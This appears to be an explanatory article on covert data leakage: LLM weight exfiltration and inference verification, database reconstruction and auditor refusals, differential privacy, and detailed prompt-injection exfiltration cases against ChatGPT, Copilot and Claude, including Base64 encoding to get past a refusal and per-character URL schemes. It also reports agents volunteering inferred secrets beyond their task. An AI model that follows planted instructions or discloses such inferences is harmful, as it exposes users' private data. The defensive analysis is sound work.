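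They compare this with earlier work by Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, who recommended encryption that gives each message only one possible form. That approach needs no extra machine, but it protects only against a corrupt device that still does its normal job. Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen note in *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs* that work on reverse firewalls often makes the same assumption. Some of Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz's designs do not need it.

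### Recomputing a language model's words

Ordinary replies from a language model leave much more room for choice than signatures do. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. An attacker who controls the server could instead choose tokens that encode stolen data, and the replies would still read naturally.

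*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies this as a way to steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Its defense resembles a signature scheme with one valid output. The server's random choices come from a seed, a starting number that always generates the same sequence of "random" numbers, so anyone with the same model, question and seed can work out which tokens the server should have sent.

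Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.3 and "okay" 0.2. One common method lays these probabilities end to end, so that "yes" covers the range from 0 to 0.5, "sure" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "okay" from 0.8 to 1. If the seed produces 0.62 for this position, the correct token is "sure". A server that sends "okay" has not followed the procedure, even though "okay" is a natural reply.

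The system logs every question, reply and seed. A separate, trusted server rechecks a random sample, which the attacker must not be able to predict. The server can run the whole recorded text through the model at once and check all the positions in parallel, which takes much less computing time than generating the original reply token by token.

The match is not always exact, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. That order may change with the number of other requests the server is handling. A tiny shift in the probabilities makes no difference if the seed produces 0.62, but if it produces 0.7999, one honest run may choose "sure" and another "okay". Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely an honest server would be to send each token with that seed, and flag tokens that are too unlikely. An attacker who wants to avoid detection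 can mostly change tokens only at near-ties like this one.

Their general bound comes from counting the replies that can pass the filter. Suppose the filter allows a reply of ℓ tokens only if an honest server would send it with probability at least 2^(−ℓτ). Since probabilities sum to at most 1, at most 2^(ℓτ) different replies can pass. A choice among N replies carries at most log₂ N bits, so the attacker's choice carries at most ℓτ bits. A smaller τ lowers this limit but flags more honest replies.

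Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four models with downloadable weights. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that it cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5 percent of what it would otherwise be, with a false alarm rate below 1 percent. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one, and by then the model might no longer be worth stealing.

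As with the slow channels of the 1980s, the limit protects only large secrets. If a data center sends out a terabyte a day, 0.5 percent is still five gigabytes, which is more than enough to leak a password. The limit also assumes that the logs and the checking server are trustworthy and that the attacker cannot signal in other ways, such as through timing.

The check shows that the server ran the model faithfully. Rinberg and colleagues state that the check does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behavior. If the model itself tends to produce words that give away a secret, rerunning it with the same seed will produce the same words, and the reply will pass.

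## Database questions that are each safe to answer

A statistical database is meant to answer questions about groups while keeping the individuals in them private. A hospital, for example, might let researchers ask how many patients over 60 have diabetes. Unlike Lampson's program or the treaty sensor, the database contains no dishonest sender, and its owner is willing to release each answer. But an outsider chooses the questions, and can pick ones whose answers reveal a secret when combined.

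*Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) describes an employer whose health insurer will say how many employees have submitted claims for a certain condition. Yesterday the answer was 416. Today, after one new employee has joined, it is 417, so the new employee has the condition. The employer could not learn much about anyone from either number alone. A rule against questions about small groups would not prevent this, because both questions cover the entire staff.

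An owner could watch for pairs of questions about nearly identical groups, but other combinations are harder to spot. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with three totals. Let each of four people count as 1 if they have the condition and 0 if they don't:

- Ann + Bob + Dee = 1
- Bob + Cal = 1
- Ann + Cal = 1

The last two totals show that Ann and Bob have the same value. If both were 1, the first total would be at least 2, so both are 0. Dee and Cal must therefore have the condition, and three answers have revealed the values of four people. If the values were bank balances, which can be any number, the same three equations would have infinitely many solutions and would not determine anyone's balance. Whether a set of answers is safe depends on the possible values as well as the questions.

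### Rebuilding a database from approximate answers

A database owner might try to protect people by making every answer slightly wrong. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out in 2003 how wrong the answers have to be. In their model, a database holds one secret bit for each of n people. An attacker can ask how many people in any subset have a 1, and each answer may be off by up to E.

Suppose first that the attacker has unlimited time and asks about every possible subset. The attacker then looks for any list of n bits that fits all the answers to within E. At least one exists, because the true list fits. Now take the people whose true bit is 1 but who have a 0 on the attacker's list. The true total for this subset is the number of people in it, and the total on the attacker's list is zero. Both are within E of the published answer, so they differ by at most 2E, and the subset contains at most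 2E people. The same argument covers mistakes in the other direction, so the attacker's list is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and answers that are off by up to 10, it is right about at least 960.

Nobody could ask all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, but Dinur and Nissim also proved a practical version. If the errors are much smaller than √n, about n(log n)² questions on randomly chosen subsets are enough, with high probability, to recover all but a small fraction of the bits. The attacker can compute this efficiently with linear programming, a standard way to solve large systems of inequalities. Later work cut the number of questions to about n. The theorem describes what happens as databases grow, so it gives no exact error rate for any one database. As a rough guide, √n is 1,000 for a million people, so errors of a few dozen would protect almost nobody from an attacker who can ask enough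 questions.

The attacker must be able to ask about unusual groups of people. According to Steinke and Ullman, the groups need not be truly random as long as they differ enough from one another, and researchers have demonstrated the attack on real systems. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a textbook's summary of the result: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

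### Refusals that give away the answer

The owner could instead give exact answers and refuse dangerous questions. A query auditor is a program that stores all earlier questions and answers, checks whether the next answer, combined with earlier ones, would expose someone, and refuses if so. This is a big improvement on checking each answer by itself, but it can still leak information.

Suppose three employees have bonuses of x₁, x₂ and x₃ thousand dollars. A questioner asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor allows the answer, 9. The questioner then asks for the larger of x₁ and x₂. If that is also 9, the answer is safe, because it doesn't show which of the two employees has the 9. If it is less than 9, the answer would show that x₃ is 9, so the auditor refuses. But a questioner who knows how the auditor works can infer from the refusal that x₃ is 9, which the auditor was trying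 to hide. Answering and refusing are both permitted actions, but the choice between them depends on the secret.

A questioner can learn bonuses from refusals. Suppose that all bonuses differ and the questioner splits the staff into groups of four. For each group, the questioner asks for the maximum of all four, then of three of them. The person left out has a 1 in 4 chance of having the top bonus, in which case the auditor refuses and the refusal reveals that person's bonus. Otherwise the questioner drops another person and asks about the remaining two, with a 1 in 3 chance of a refusal. The chance of exposing someone in each group is 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2, so the questioner learns the exact bonus of one employee in eight, on average.

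A single refusal can reveal everyone's data. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Nissim, the auditor says that three people's numbers add up to 15, then refuses to give the largest. If the largest were 7, it could belong to any of the three people, so the auditor could safely give it. Answering is unsafe only if the largest is 5, because then all three numbers must be 5. Anyone who sees the refusal can therefore work out all three numbers.

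In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a repair called "simulatable auditing" (published in journal form as *Denials leak information*, 2013). Their auditor decides whether to refuse using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the questioner already knows. It checks every database that fits the earlier answers, and refuses if the new answer would expose someone in any of them. The questioner could run the same procedure and predict every refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new. This applies noninterference to refusals. If two databases match on everything released so far, the auditor must make the same decision for both.

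The drawback is that the auditor refuses many harmless questions. After it has revealed that the largest of the three bonuses is 9, it must always refuse to give the larger of x₁ and x₂, because an answer below 9 would reveal that x₃ is 9. If each employee is equally likely to have the top bonus, the leaky auditor would answer that question two times in three.

The problem is even worse for yes-or-no data because, as Shmatikov points out, a count might always turn out to equal the size of the group, which would expose everyone in it. An auditor that refuses whenever exposure is possible would therefore have to refuse every count. Kenthapadi and colleagues also developed a probabilistic version, in which the auditor refuses only if the answer is too likely to substantially change the odds on someone's value.

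Each auditor has a record of only its own answers, so it cannot account for what the questioner learned from public records, another database or a colleague who asked the other half of the questions.

### A budget for all the answers together

Differential privacy, which grew out of Dinur and Nissim's work, avoids having to guess what the questioner knows. It compares two databases, x and x′, that differ in only one person's record. A randomized method M of answering is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible output y,

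e^(−ε) ≤ P[M(x) = y] / P[M(x′) = y] ≤ e^ε

Changing one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. This is a relational property and a graded form of noninterference. At ε = 0, the output would not depend on anyone's record. Suppose the employer knows every record except the new employee's, and thinks it equally likely that this person does or doesn't have the condition. After an answer with ε = 0.1, the employer can be at most 52.5 percent sure either way. With ε = 1, the limit is 73 percent.

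For a count, the insurer can meet this requirement by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The typical error (the standard deviation) is then about 1.4/ε. In Steinke and Ullman's illustration, the insurer reports 420 instead of 416 on the first day and 415 instead of 417 on the second. Subtracting one report from the other no longer gives reliable information about the new employee.

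If the employer could ask the same question hundreds of times and get fresh noise each time, the noise would average out. The insurer could repeat its first answer instead, but this does not stop an attacker who asks many different questions. The guarantee therefore has to cover the whole sequence of answers.

The basic composition rule, which Steinke (2022), in *Composition Basics*, proves in a few lines, is that the values of ε add up. If the noise in each answer is independent, the probability of a whole series of answers is the product of the separate probabilities. The ratios between the two databases therefore multiply, and the exponents add. Suppose the insurer sets a total budget of ε = 1 and answers three questions, with ε = 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

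e^0.5 × e^0.3 × e^0.2 = e^(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = e^1 ≈ 2.72

The typical errors are about 2.8, 4.7 and 7.1 people. The budget is now used up, so the insurer has to refuse all further questions about these data. This refusal reveals nothing if the insurer fixed how much of the budget each question uses without looking at the data, because it then depends only on a running total that the employer can also keep. Limits on cumulative disclosure by AI agents work similarly. For example, a running total kept Pandey and colleagues' calendar agent within its user's consent.

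The rule still works when the employer chooses each question after seeing the last answer, and when a second organization releases its own differentially private statistics about the same people. The sum holds even if neither organization knows what the other published, but someone has to add the two budgets to know the total.

Accuracy suffers as the questions multiply. If the insurer divides a total of ε = 1 equally among k counts, the basic rule requires noise of scale k in each. An "advanced" composition rule lets the noise grow only with √k, in return for tolerating a small probability, δ, of exceeding the limit. The formulas in *Composition Basics* give these typical errors per answer, with δ set to one in a million:

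| Number of counts | Basic rule | Advanced rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 14 | 24 |
| 100 | 141 | 77 |
| 10,000 | 14,142 | 770 |

An error of 77 hardly matters in a count of a million people, but it distorts a count of 417 and makes a count of 20 useless, so it mainly harms statistics about small groups. Steinke also shows that the basic rule cannot be improved without allowing some exceptions. In the worst case, the leaks add up in full, but this requires all k random errors to be positive, which has a probability of only 1 in 2ᵏ.

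Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST finalized guidelines for evaluating it, to help buyers judge vendors' claims, such as a promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the data. Such a promise means little unless the vendor also states the total ε.

### An assistant that works out a secret deal

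An AI assistant can combine answers without being asked. In a hypothetical case from OODA Loop's *The agent didn't leak anything. It just figured something out*, an assistant compares a banker's calendar with the legal team's and correctly infers that an unannounced transaction is under way. It then adds "the deal is moving" to a briefing for an executive who is not cleared to know. The assistant had permission to read both calendars and never opened a confidential document. Each read would pass a permission check, and a filter for text copied from confidential files would find none.

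Differential privacy is a poor fit for this case because the assistant needs exact meeting times and the secret is a pattern across many calendar entries. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 for one entry weakens to ε = 2 for a deal that affects twenty.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, measured how readily assistants disclose such conclusions. In their example, an assistant preparing an expense report finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch appointment, a contact card identifying the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and a web search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. It then tells the user's manager that the user may be looking for another job. They wrote 1,000 test cases in which two to five records together support a sensitive conclusion that no single record supports and that the user's task doesn't require.

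Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0 percent of the tasks on average, and stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 percent of cases. That rate rose from 78.7 percent when the conclusion depended on two records to 93.4 percent when it depended on five. The models could have completed the tasks without disclosing the conclusion. In one case, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B read the same records and both correctly confirmed that two files matched, but only Qwen3-32B explained that a code in them referred to custody and a court outcome.

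Telling the models to be discreet helped only a little. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, Qiao and colleagues tried three privacy instructions, and leakage stayed above 86 percent with each. With reasoning on, the best instruction reduced leakage from 81.4 to 69.8 percent. Extra training reduced Qwen3-32B's leakage from 78.4 to 64.8 percent on a separate set of cases.

Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that these figures do not measure how often assistants leak in ordinary use. They built every case around a secret and put a piece of it in each record that the task required. Finding scattered clues in a company's files is harder. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) asked agents questions that depend on facts no company record states. In one example, the sales system lists "timing" as the reason a customer dropped a purchase, but on a recorded call the customer blames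 an outage. The best of 12 agents answered correctly in 18 of 24 attempts, while four of the six models behind the agents managed at most 6. Some companies' secrets may therefore be safe partly because their assistants are not skilled enough to piece them together, and better models will remove that protection.

Tests of inference can also mistake luck for skill. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, separates the two with a simple formula:

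score = L × R + G

L is the share of questions whose answers the available records support, R is the share of those that the system gets right, and G is the share of all questions that it gets right by guessing. Suppose the records support answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the system gets 30 of those right and correctly guesses another 15. Its score is L × R + G = 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.15 = 45 percent, but only 30 of those percentage points come from answers based on the records. If few companies have a deal pending, a system that always answers "no deal" will score well without reading the records.

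Al Ameen tested six systems, four of them language models, with 128 questions about the private affairs of 16 invented firms. For 56 of the questions, no system ever gave the correct answer, and always giving the most common answer would have earned most of every system's score. Qiao and colleagues' results are less open to this objection because the team checked that the records in each case supported the conclusion. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) adds evidence from real people's data, describing a system that drew inferences about study participants from their phones. Many of the inferences concerned sensitive subjects, and they were often more accurate and specific than the advertising industry's.

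Sometimes an outsider can infer private facts by combining what an assistant reveals in separate steps. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) considers research agents that read a company's private documents and also search the web. An observer can piece together private facts from a series of harmless-looking searches. The paper proposes training the agent with a penalty for searches that, combined with earlier ones, help a simulated observer. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) divides the data among several agents. One agent might match customer numbers to names and another match them to products, so anyone who questions both can find out who bought what. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, concludes that controls on single steps are less effective against such combined disclosures than against any other kind.

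A company can make its records less revealing. Al Ameen replaced revealing passages with true but vaguer ones, much as a banker might write "meeting" in a calendar instead of the name of the target company. Four language models could then no longer infer any fact that depended on a single passage, and the method required less editing than deleting the passages. A deal that shows up in the timing of twenty meetings is harder to hide this way.

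Refusals can also reveal information. Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant whether the banker and the legal team are working on a deal. If the assistant says "no" when they aren't and declines to comment when they are, declining confirms the deal. Under Kenthapadi and colleagues' rule, the assistant would decline to answer every such question, whatever the calendars contain.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls the general problem unsolved but suggests partial measures, including limits on which sources an agent may combine. For example, a bank could forbid any one assistant from reading both the bankers' and the lawyers' calendars. That would prevent this inference, but the assistant could no longer find a time for a banker and a lawyer to meet.

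## Assistants that may open only approved links

Opening a web page sends information as well as receiving it, because the website gets the requested address and usually keeps it in a log. If an AI assistant opens an address that ends in "data=smith", the site's owner can read "smith" in the log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the user may never notice, because assistants also open addresses in the background, for instance to load an image or preview a link.

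In 2025 and 2026, three companies relied on checking each action to keep their assistants from leaking private data. GitHub's Copilot Chat displayed only images whose addresses GitHub had signed. OpenAI's ChatGPT opened an address only in the exact form it had received. Anthropic's Claude opened only addresses the user had typed or it had found while searching and browsing. Security researchers got private data out of all three without breaking these rules. They gave the assistant a separate approved address for each letter of the alphabet and had it spell out the data by opening the matching addresses in order.

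### How an outsider steers an assistant

Unlike the employer who attacked an insurer's statistics, who could only choose questions, someone who attacks an AI assistant can also tell it what to do. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the assistant reads, such as an email, a shared file or a web page, and the assistant follows them. A language model receives the user's request and the text of the page as one series of words, and it has no fully reliable way to tell whose instructions to follow. If the instructions are in white text on a white background, the user can't see them but the model can still read them.

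To steal private data through an assistant, an attacker needs the assistant to have access to that data, to read material the attacker can write, and to have some way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*. Web browsing supplies the last two, because a page can contain hostile instructions and the request for the next page can carry the data away.

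*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes a simple attack the company carried out in 2025 on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. The user had connected Deep Research to a Gmail account. Radware sent the user an email that appeared to be about a staff restructuring but contained instructions for the agent to find an employee's name and home address in the inbox, add them to the end of a URL and open it. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent read this one with the rest and followed its instructions.

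Radware's first attempts failed because the agent identified a plain request to send out personal details as malicious. Radware succeeded by telling the agent to convert the details to Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as a string of characters, supposedly to keep them secure. The model did the conversion before it passed the request to the software that opens pages, so that software received only a meaningless-looking string. This attack succeeded every time in repeated tests. A filter that searches outgoing requests for names and street addresses would also have missed the encoded details.

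The requests came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so an employer's security software could not have detected them. Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it resolved on September 3.

The obvious fix is to let the assistant open only addresses that someone else has written, so that it cannot put a name into one.

### Images that GitHub had signed

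GitHub already had such a rule for images. It hosts software projects, many of them private, and its assistant, Copilot Chat, answers questions about their code. The assistant has the same permissions as the person asking, so it can read that person's private projects.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how one of the company's researchers attacked GitHub's Copilot assistant in June 2025. The researcher put instructions in a pull request, which is a proposal to change a project's code, using a hidden comment that did not appear on the page but that Copilot could read. When anyone asked Copilot about the proposal, it followed the researcher's instructions.

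Images were a promising way to get data out, because a browser loads them without a click. However, GitHub's pages block images loaded directly from other companies' sites. Many project descriptions include outside images, so GitHub runs a proxy server called Camo and replaces each outside image's address with a Camo address that includes a cryptographic signature. When a browser requests the image, Camo checks the signature and, if it is valid, fetches the image from the original site.

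The signature certified that GitHub had produced the address. Copilot could not forge a signature, so it could not invent an image address containing a piece of private code. But GitHub would sign an image address for anyone who submitted it in the ordinary way. The researcher obtained a signed address for each letter and symbol in advance and put them all in the hidden instructions, which told Copilot to display the private text as a series of images, one for each character. Every image was a single transparent pixel, so the user saw nothing.

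The user's browser contacted only Camo, but Camo fetched the images from the researcher's server, and the researcher could read the text from the server's log. The treaty sensor had worked the same way, carrying its message in the choice among valid signatures. A cache, which keeps copies of files for reuse, might have spoiled the attack, because it would have supplied the image for a second "e" from its stored copy, and the request would not have reached the researcher. To prevent this, Copilot added a new random number to the end of each address.

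With this method, the researcher extracted the description of an unpatched security flaw from a private project. Copilot also searched the victim's code for "AWS_KEY", a common label for Amazon cloud credentials, and sent out what it found. GitHub fixed the vulnerability on August 14, 2025, by disabling image display in Copilot Chat. The attack became public in October, according to *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The OECD classifies the attack as an incident that caused harm, but Legit Security describes only its own demonstrations.

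### Addresses opened exactly as supplied

OpenAI responded to attacks like ShadowLeak with a stricter rule that let ChatGPT open an address only in the exact form it had received. ChatGPT refused to add anything to the end, even when explicitly instructed to. This certified that ChatGPT had not written any part of the address.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Zvika Babo, one of the ShadowLeak researchers, got around the rule. This time the attacker's email contained 37 complete addresses, one for each letter, each digit and the space. ChatGPT had to find the sensitive text, convert it to lower case and open the matching addresses one at a time. To send "Ann Lee", it would open the addresses for a, n, n, space, l, e and e. Each request is a choice among 37, so by the log₂ N limit it can carry up to 5.2 bits.

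Requests do not always arrive in the order the assistant makes them. Babo therefore used a separate address for each character in each position, such as one for "a" in first place and another for "a" in second place. Covering the letters and digits for a block of ten characters takes 360 addresses, which fit easily in an email. The receiving server can sort the requests afterward.

As with ShadowLeak, the requests went directly from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's. The victim only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. In another variant, the attack stole a list of email addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server automatically sent the same malicious email to each address.

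Babo also found a way to make the leak permanent through ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about the user between conversations. OpenAI had foreseen that an attacker might plant instructions there, so it did not allow ChatGPT to use memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail. Each step was permitted separately, though, and OpenAI had overlooked the reverse order, in which ChatGPT used memory first and the connected service afterwards. A file that the user shared could plant an instruction in memory to look up a certain email before every reply, and that email supplied the addresses.

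Babo reported the attack on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. Radware made it public on January 8, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. CCStartup's *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026) reports that after the fix, ChatGPT would no longer open a link from an email unless the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat.

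### Links found on a web page

Claude's web tool had a similar weakness. It would open an address if the user had typed it, if a web search had returned it, or if it was linked from a page Claude had already opened. These rules ensured that every address came from outside the model, but not that it came from someone the user trusted.

Anthropic knew that the rule left a gap. Before the attack became public, it warned of a "residual risk" in its developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*. It suggested that developers worried about leaks could turn the tool off, limit the number of requests or restrict it to known safe sites. The tool had no default limit on requests. When it first appeared, Willison (2025) had hoped that it would open only addresses from the user, and was disappointed that the rule was looser.

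In *The Memory Heist*, the developer Ayush Paul (2026) exploited Claude's permission to follow links. Paul built a website whose home page linked to 27 pages, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. The page for "a" linked to 27 more, for "aa", "ab" and so on. The site generated these pages as Claude reached them. Paul asked Claude to spell out a name by navigating the site, and in the log Claude moved from "a" to "ay" to "ayu" and eventually to "ayush-paul".

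Each step was a choice among only 27 links and could carry up to 4.75 bits, so ten steps could carry up to 47.5. Eight steps were enough to reach any of 27⁸ addresses, or about 282 billion. Claude didn't need to defeat a cache, because it never opened the same address twice, or to number the positions, because the last address contained the entire message.

In this first test, Claude was doing what its user had asked. To attack an unsuspecting user, Paul disguised the site as a coffee shop behind a fake security check from Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites from unwanted automated visitors. The check told AI assistants to identify their users by spelling out the users' details through the links. The site showed the check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person inspecting the page would probably not have seen it.

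Claude keeps a summary of the user's recent conversations and can search the older ones. In Paul's demonstration, it revealed the user's name, employer and hometown, which are common answers to security questions. The website's owner could read them in the log, while the conversation on the user's screen looked ordinary.

Paul published the attack on July 9, 2026. Willison and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* both report that Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links on the pages it opens. Anthropic did not pay Paul a reward, saying its own staff had already found the problem.

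### Addresses that were public before the conversation

On January 28, 2026, OpenAI announced a broader rule for the addresses that ChatGPT opens automatically. A web crawler with no access to users' conversations, accounts or other personal data compiles an index of public addresses. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, it checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it isn't, ChatGPT either looks for another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

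OpenAI preferred this to a list of trusted websites for two reasons. Many respectable sites have links that immediately forward the visitor to another site, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's. And a list short enough to be safe would exclude much of the web, giving users so many warnings that they would learn to click through them.

The new rule protects well against an assistant that writes private data into an address, because an address that was public before a conversation began is very unlikely to contain anything from that conversation. The rule would have blocked ShadowLeak, whose addresses included the victim's details. It would also make a site like Paul's impractical, since no crawler is likely to index 282 billion nonsense pages. OpenAI's stated aim is only to keep the agent from quietly leaking a user's data "through the URL itself". OpenAI does not promise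 that a page is truthful or free of malicious instructions.

An agent that may open only indexed addresses can still send a message through which ones it opens. The security researcher Johann Rehberger says in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that OpenAI points this out in its technical paper on the rule, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. An attacker with a medium-sized blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for one per letter and digit. The hidden instructions only have to explain which page stands for which character. With thousands of pages, the attacker could assign a whole word to each page.

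To read the leaked data, the attacker needs access to the site's log. If an assistant spells out a password by opening articles in a public encyclopedia, the encyclopedia's operators could in principle decode it, but an outsider would learn nothing. Most attackers therefore can't use most of the index, but they can still use any of their own pages that are in it.

Rehberger described using one address per character in 2023, two years before CamoLeak, and reported a related leak through images to OpenAI and Microsoft that spring. Microsoft blocked such images in its chatbot in May. OpenAI introduced a first check on addresses that December, but Rehberger found ways around it and discovered that the iPhone and Mac apps did not use it. Rehberger warns that even a sound rule protects users only where every team of developers remembers to apply it.

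### What each limit takes away

Rehberger suggests two ways to make the remaining channel less useful. The assistant could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so opening it again sends no new request, or it could refuse to open the same address twice in one session. Requests may also arrive out of order, which makes them harder to decode.

The log₂ N limit shows how much each of these obstacles is worth. Suppose that an attacker has 36 indexed pages and the assistant opens exactly eight of them. What matters is how many different patterns of requests the attacker can tell apart:

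| What reaches the attacker's log | Distinguishable patterns | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats allowed, order visible | 36⁸ ≈ 2.8 trillion | 41.4 |
| No repeats, order visible | 36 × 35 × … × 29 ≈ 1.2 trillion | 40.2 |
| Repeats allowed, order lost | About 145 million | 27.1 |
| No repeats, order lost | About 30 million | 24.9 |

Forbidding repeats lowers the limit by barely more than one bit. It disrupts the simplest code, because the assistant can no longer send the second "n" in "Ann", but an attacker can set aside a few extra pages for repeated letters. The limit falls much further if the attacker cannot tell what order the pages arrived in. Eight different pages can arrive in 8! = 40,320 orders, so the limit falls by log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits.

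Even then, many secrets would leak. Suppose the assistant spells the user's birthplace, and the log shows one request each for b, e, l, m, n, o, r and u, in no particular order. Anyone with a list of large cities can work out that the answer is Melbourne. A random password with eight different characters is safer, because the attacker would have 40,320 arrangements to try. A website that locks the account after five wrong guesses would probably stop the attacker, but without such a limit, a computer could try every arrangement in almost no time.

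The attacker can also make up for the lost order by using more pages. Under Babo's numbering scheme, eight positions with 36 possible characters each require 8 × 36 = 288 addresses. The assistant opens one address from each position's group of 36, so no page repeats and the order of arrival doesn't matter. This again allows 36⁸ possible messages, or 41.4 bits. With 1,024 indexed pages and a code that uses every possible set of eight, eight requests can carry 64.7 bits without repeats or order.

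A cap on the number of requests is harder to get around, but how much the assistant can leak under it also depends on the number of addresses. If the assistant can make at most two requests, it can send about 10.4 bits with 36 addresses and 20 bits with 1,024. A shop with a million indexed and numbered product pages could receive any six-digit code in a single request. No cap above zero protects a yes-or-no secret, because the assistant can send it by making one request or none.

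A monitor that remembers earlier requests could look for suspicious patterns. Radware recommends software that continuously compares an agent's behavior with what the user wanted. Such software might well have caught the attacks on ChatGPT and Claude, since few people ask an assistant to open a series of pages that differ by one letter. But the attacker could use ordinary-looking pages about coffee machines, and nobody could tell from the log of a single conversation whether the assistant was comparing prices or leaking a password.

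### Turning the feature off

GitHub and Anthropic both ended their leaks by removing a feature. GitHub probably lost little by removing images, since an assistant can usually explain code without them. Following links is more useful. A manual may be spread over twenty pages that link to one another, and Claude can now open the next page only if the user supplies its address or a search returns it. Attackers might still exploit search results by getting a separate page for each letter into the search engine and trying to have Claude look them up, although this would be slower and less reliable than using a page of links.

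*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting offered first to organizations in February and then to personal accounts in June. With it on, ChatGPT browses only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored, and no live requests leave OpenAI's network. A malicious page may still persuade the assistant to open the pages for a, n and n in that order, but the attacker's server logs no requests. The setting hides the assistant's choices from the attacker without reducing their number, provided that OpenAI does not update its stored copies in response to what an assistant opens.

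Lockdown Mode removes much of what makes ChatGPT an agent. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, as of early December 2026, the setting turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode, prevents ChatGPT from downloading files or retrieving images from the web, and may leave search results out of date. Someone checking whether a flight is on time would have to turn it off, which users can do for a single chat. OpenAI recommends the setting for people who handle sensitive data and says it is not for everyone. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, wrote of it, "This looks really good to me."

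Lockdown Mode does not cover network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and OpenAI does not guarantee that the setting will prevent every leak. Companies can still let ChatGPT use other apps while it is on. OpenAI advises their administrators to consider who can see the result of each action, which is a better test than whether the content looks harmless. If ChatGPT adds a note to a file that only trusted colleagues can open, an attacker will have trouble reading it. OpenAI advises against allowing any action whose effects an outsider might see, even when the app is trustworthy.

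Another option is to keep the secret away from the assistant. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes Anthropic's principle that credentials cannot leak from a sandbox if they never enter it. This works well for a password, since a separate program can log in for the assistant, but less well for memories of past conversations, which the assistant has to read to use. A user could turn off memory before asking Claude to visit unfamiliar websites, but would then have to explain everything again.

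Better resistance to prompt injection would help with all these attacks, but assistants are still easy to mislead. Tencent's *Why AI Agent's Memory Becomes Attacker's Data Goldmine* (August 2026) described a scanner that tests agents for the weakness Paul had found. Such a scanner can show that an agent falls for a particular trick, but not that it would resist a different one. Constantin's *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (September 1, 2026) reported that a researcher who asked Anthropic's programming agent only to summarize a website got it to run an attacker's code in up to 80 percent of attempts. Anthropic responded that the tool was behaving as designed.

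A less drastic rule than turning off browsing would let the assistant browse freely until it reads something private, then block live requests. This is Schneider's rule against sending after reading, and a monitor can enforce it. But if an assistant loads a summary of the user's life at the start of every conversation, the block would apply immediately. Some defences are designed to avoid such blanket bans by labelling individual pieces of data and restricting only the actions that depend on them.

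## Agents whose tool calls are checked by data labels

Information-flow control labels data and tracks the labels as an agent uses it. The labels record who may read each item and whether an outsider could have tampered with it. Before each tool call, a fixed program checks the labels against a rule, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. The language model has no part in that decision, so an attacker who misleads the model still has to get past this check.

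Two systems brought this method to AI agents in 2025. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, and a team at Microsoft introduced FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). Both can stop an agent from copying a secret to the wrong person, but they are much weaker against an agent that reveals the secret by choosing which permitted call to make.

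### One summary, from mailbox to manager

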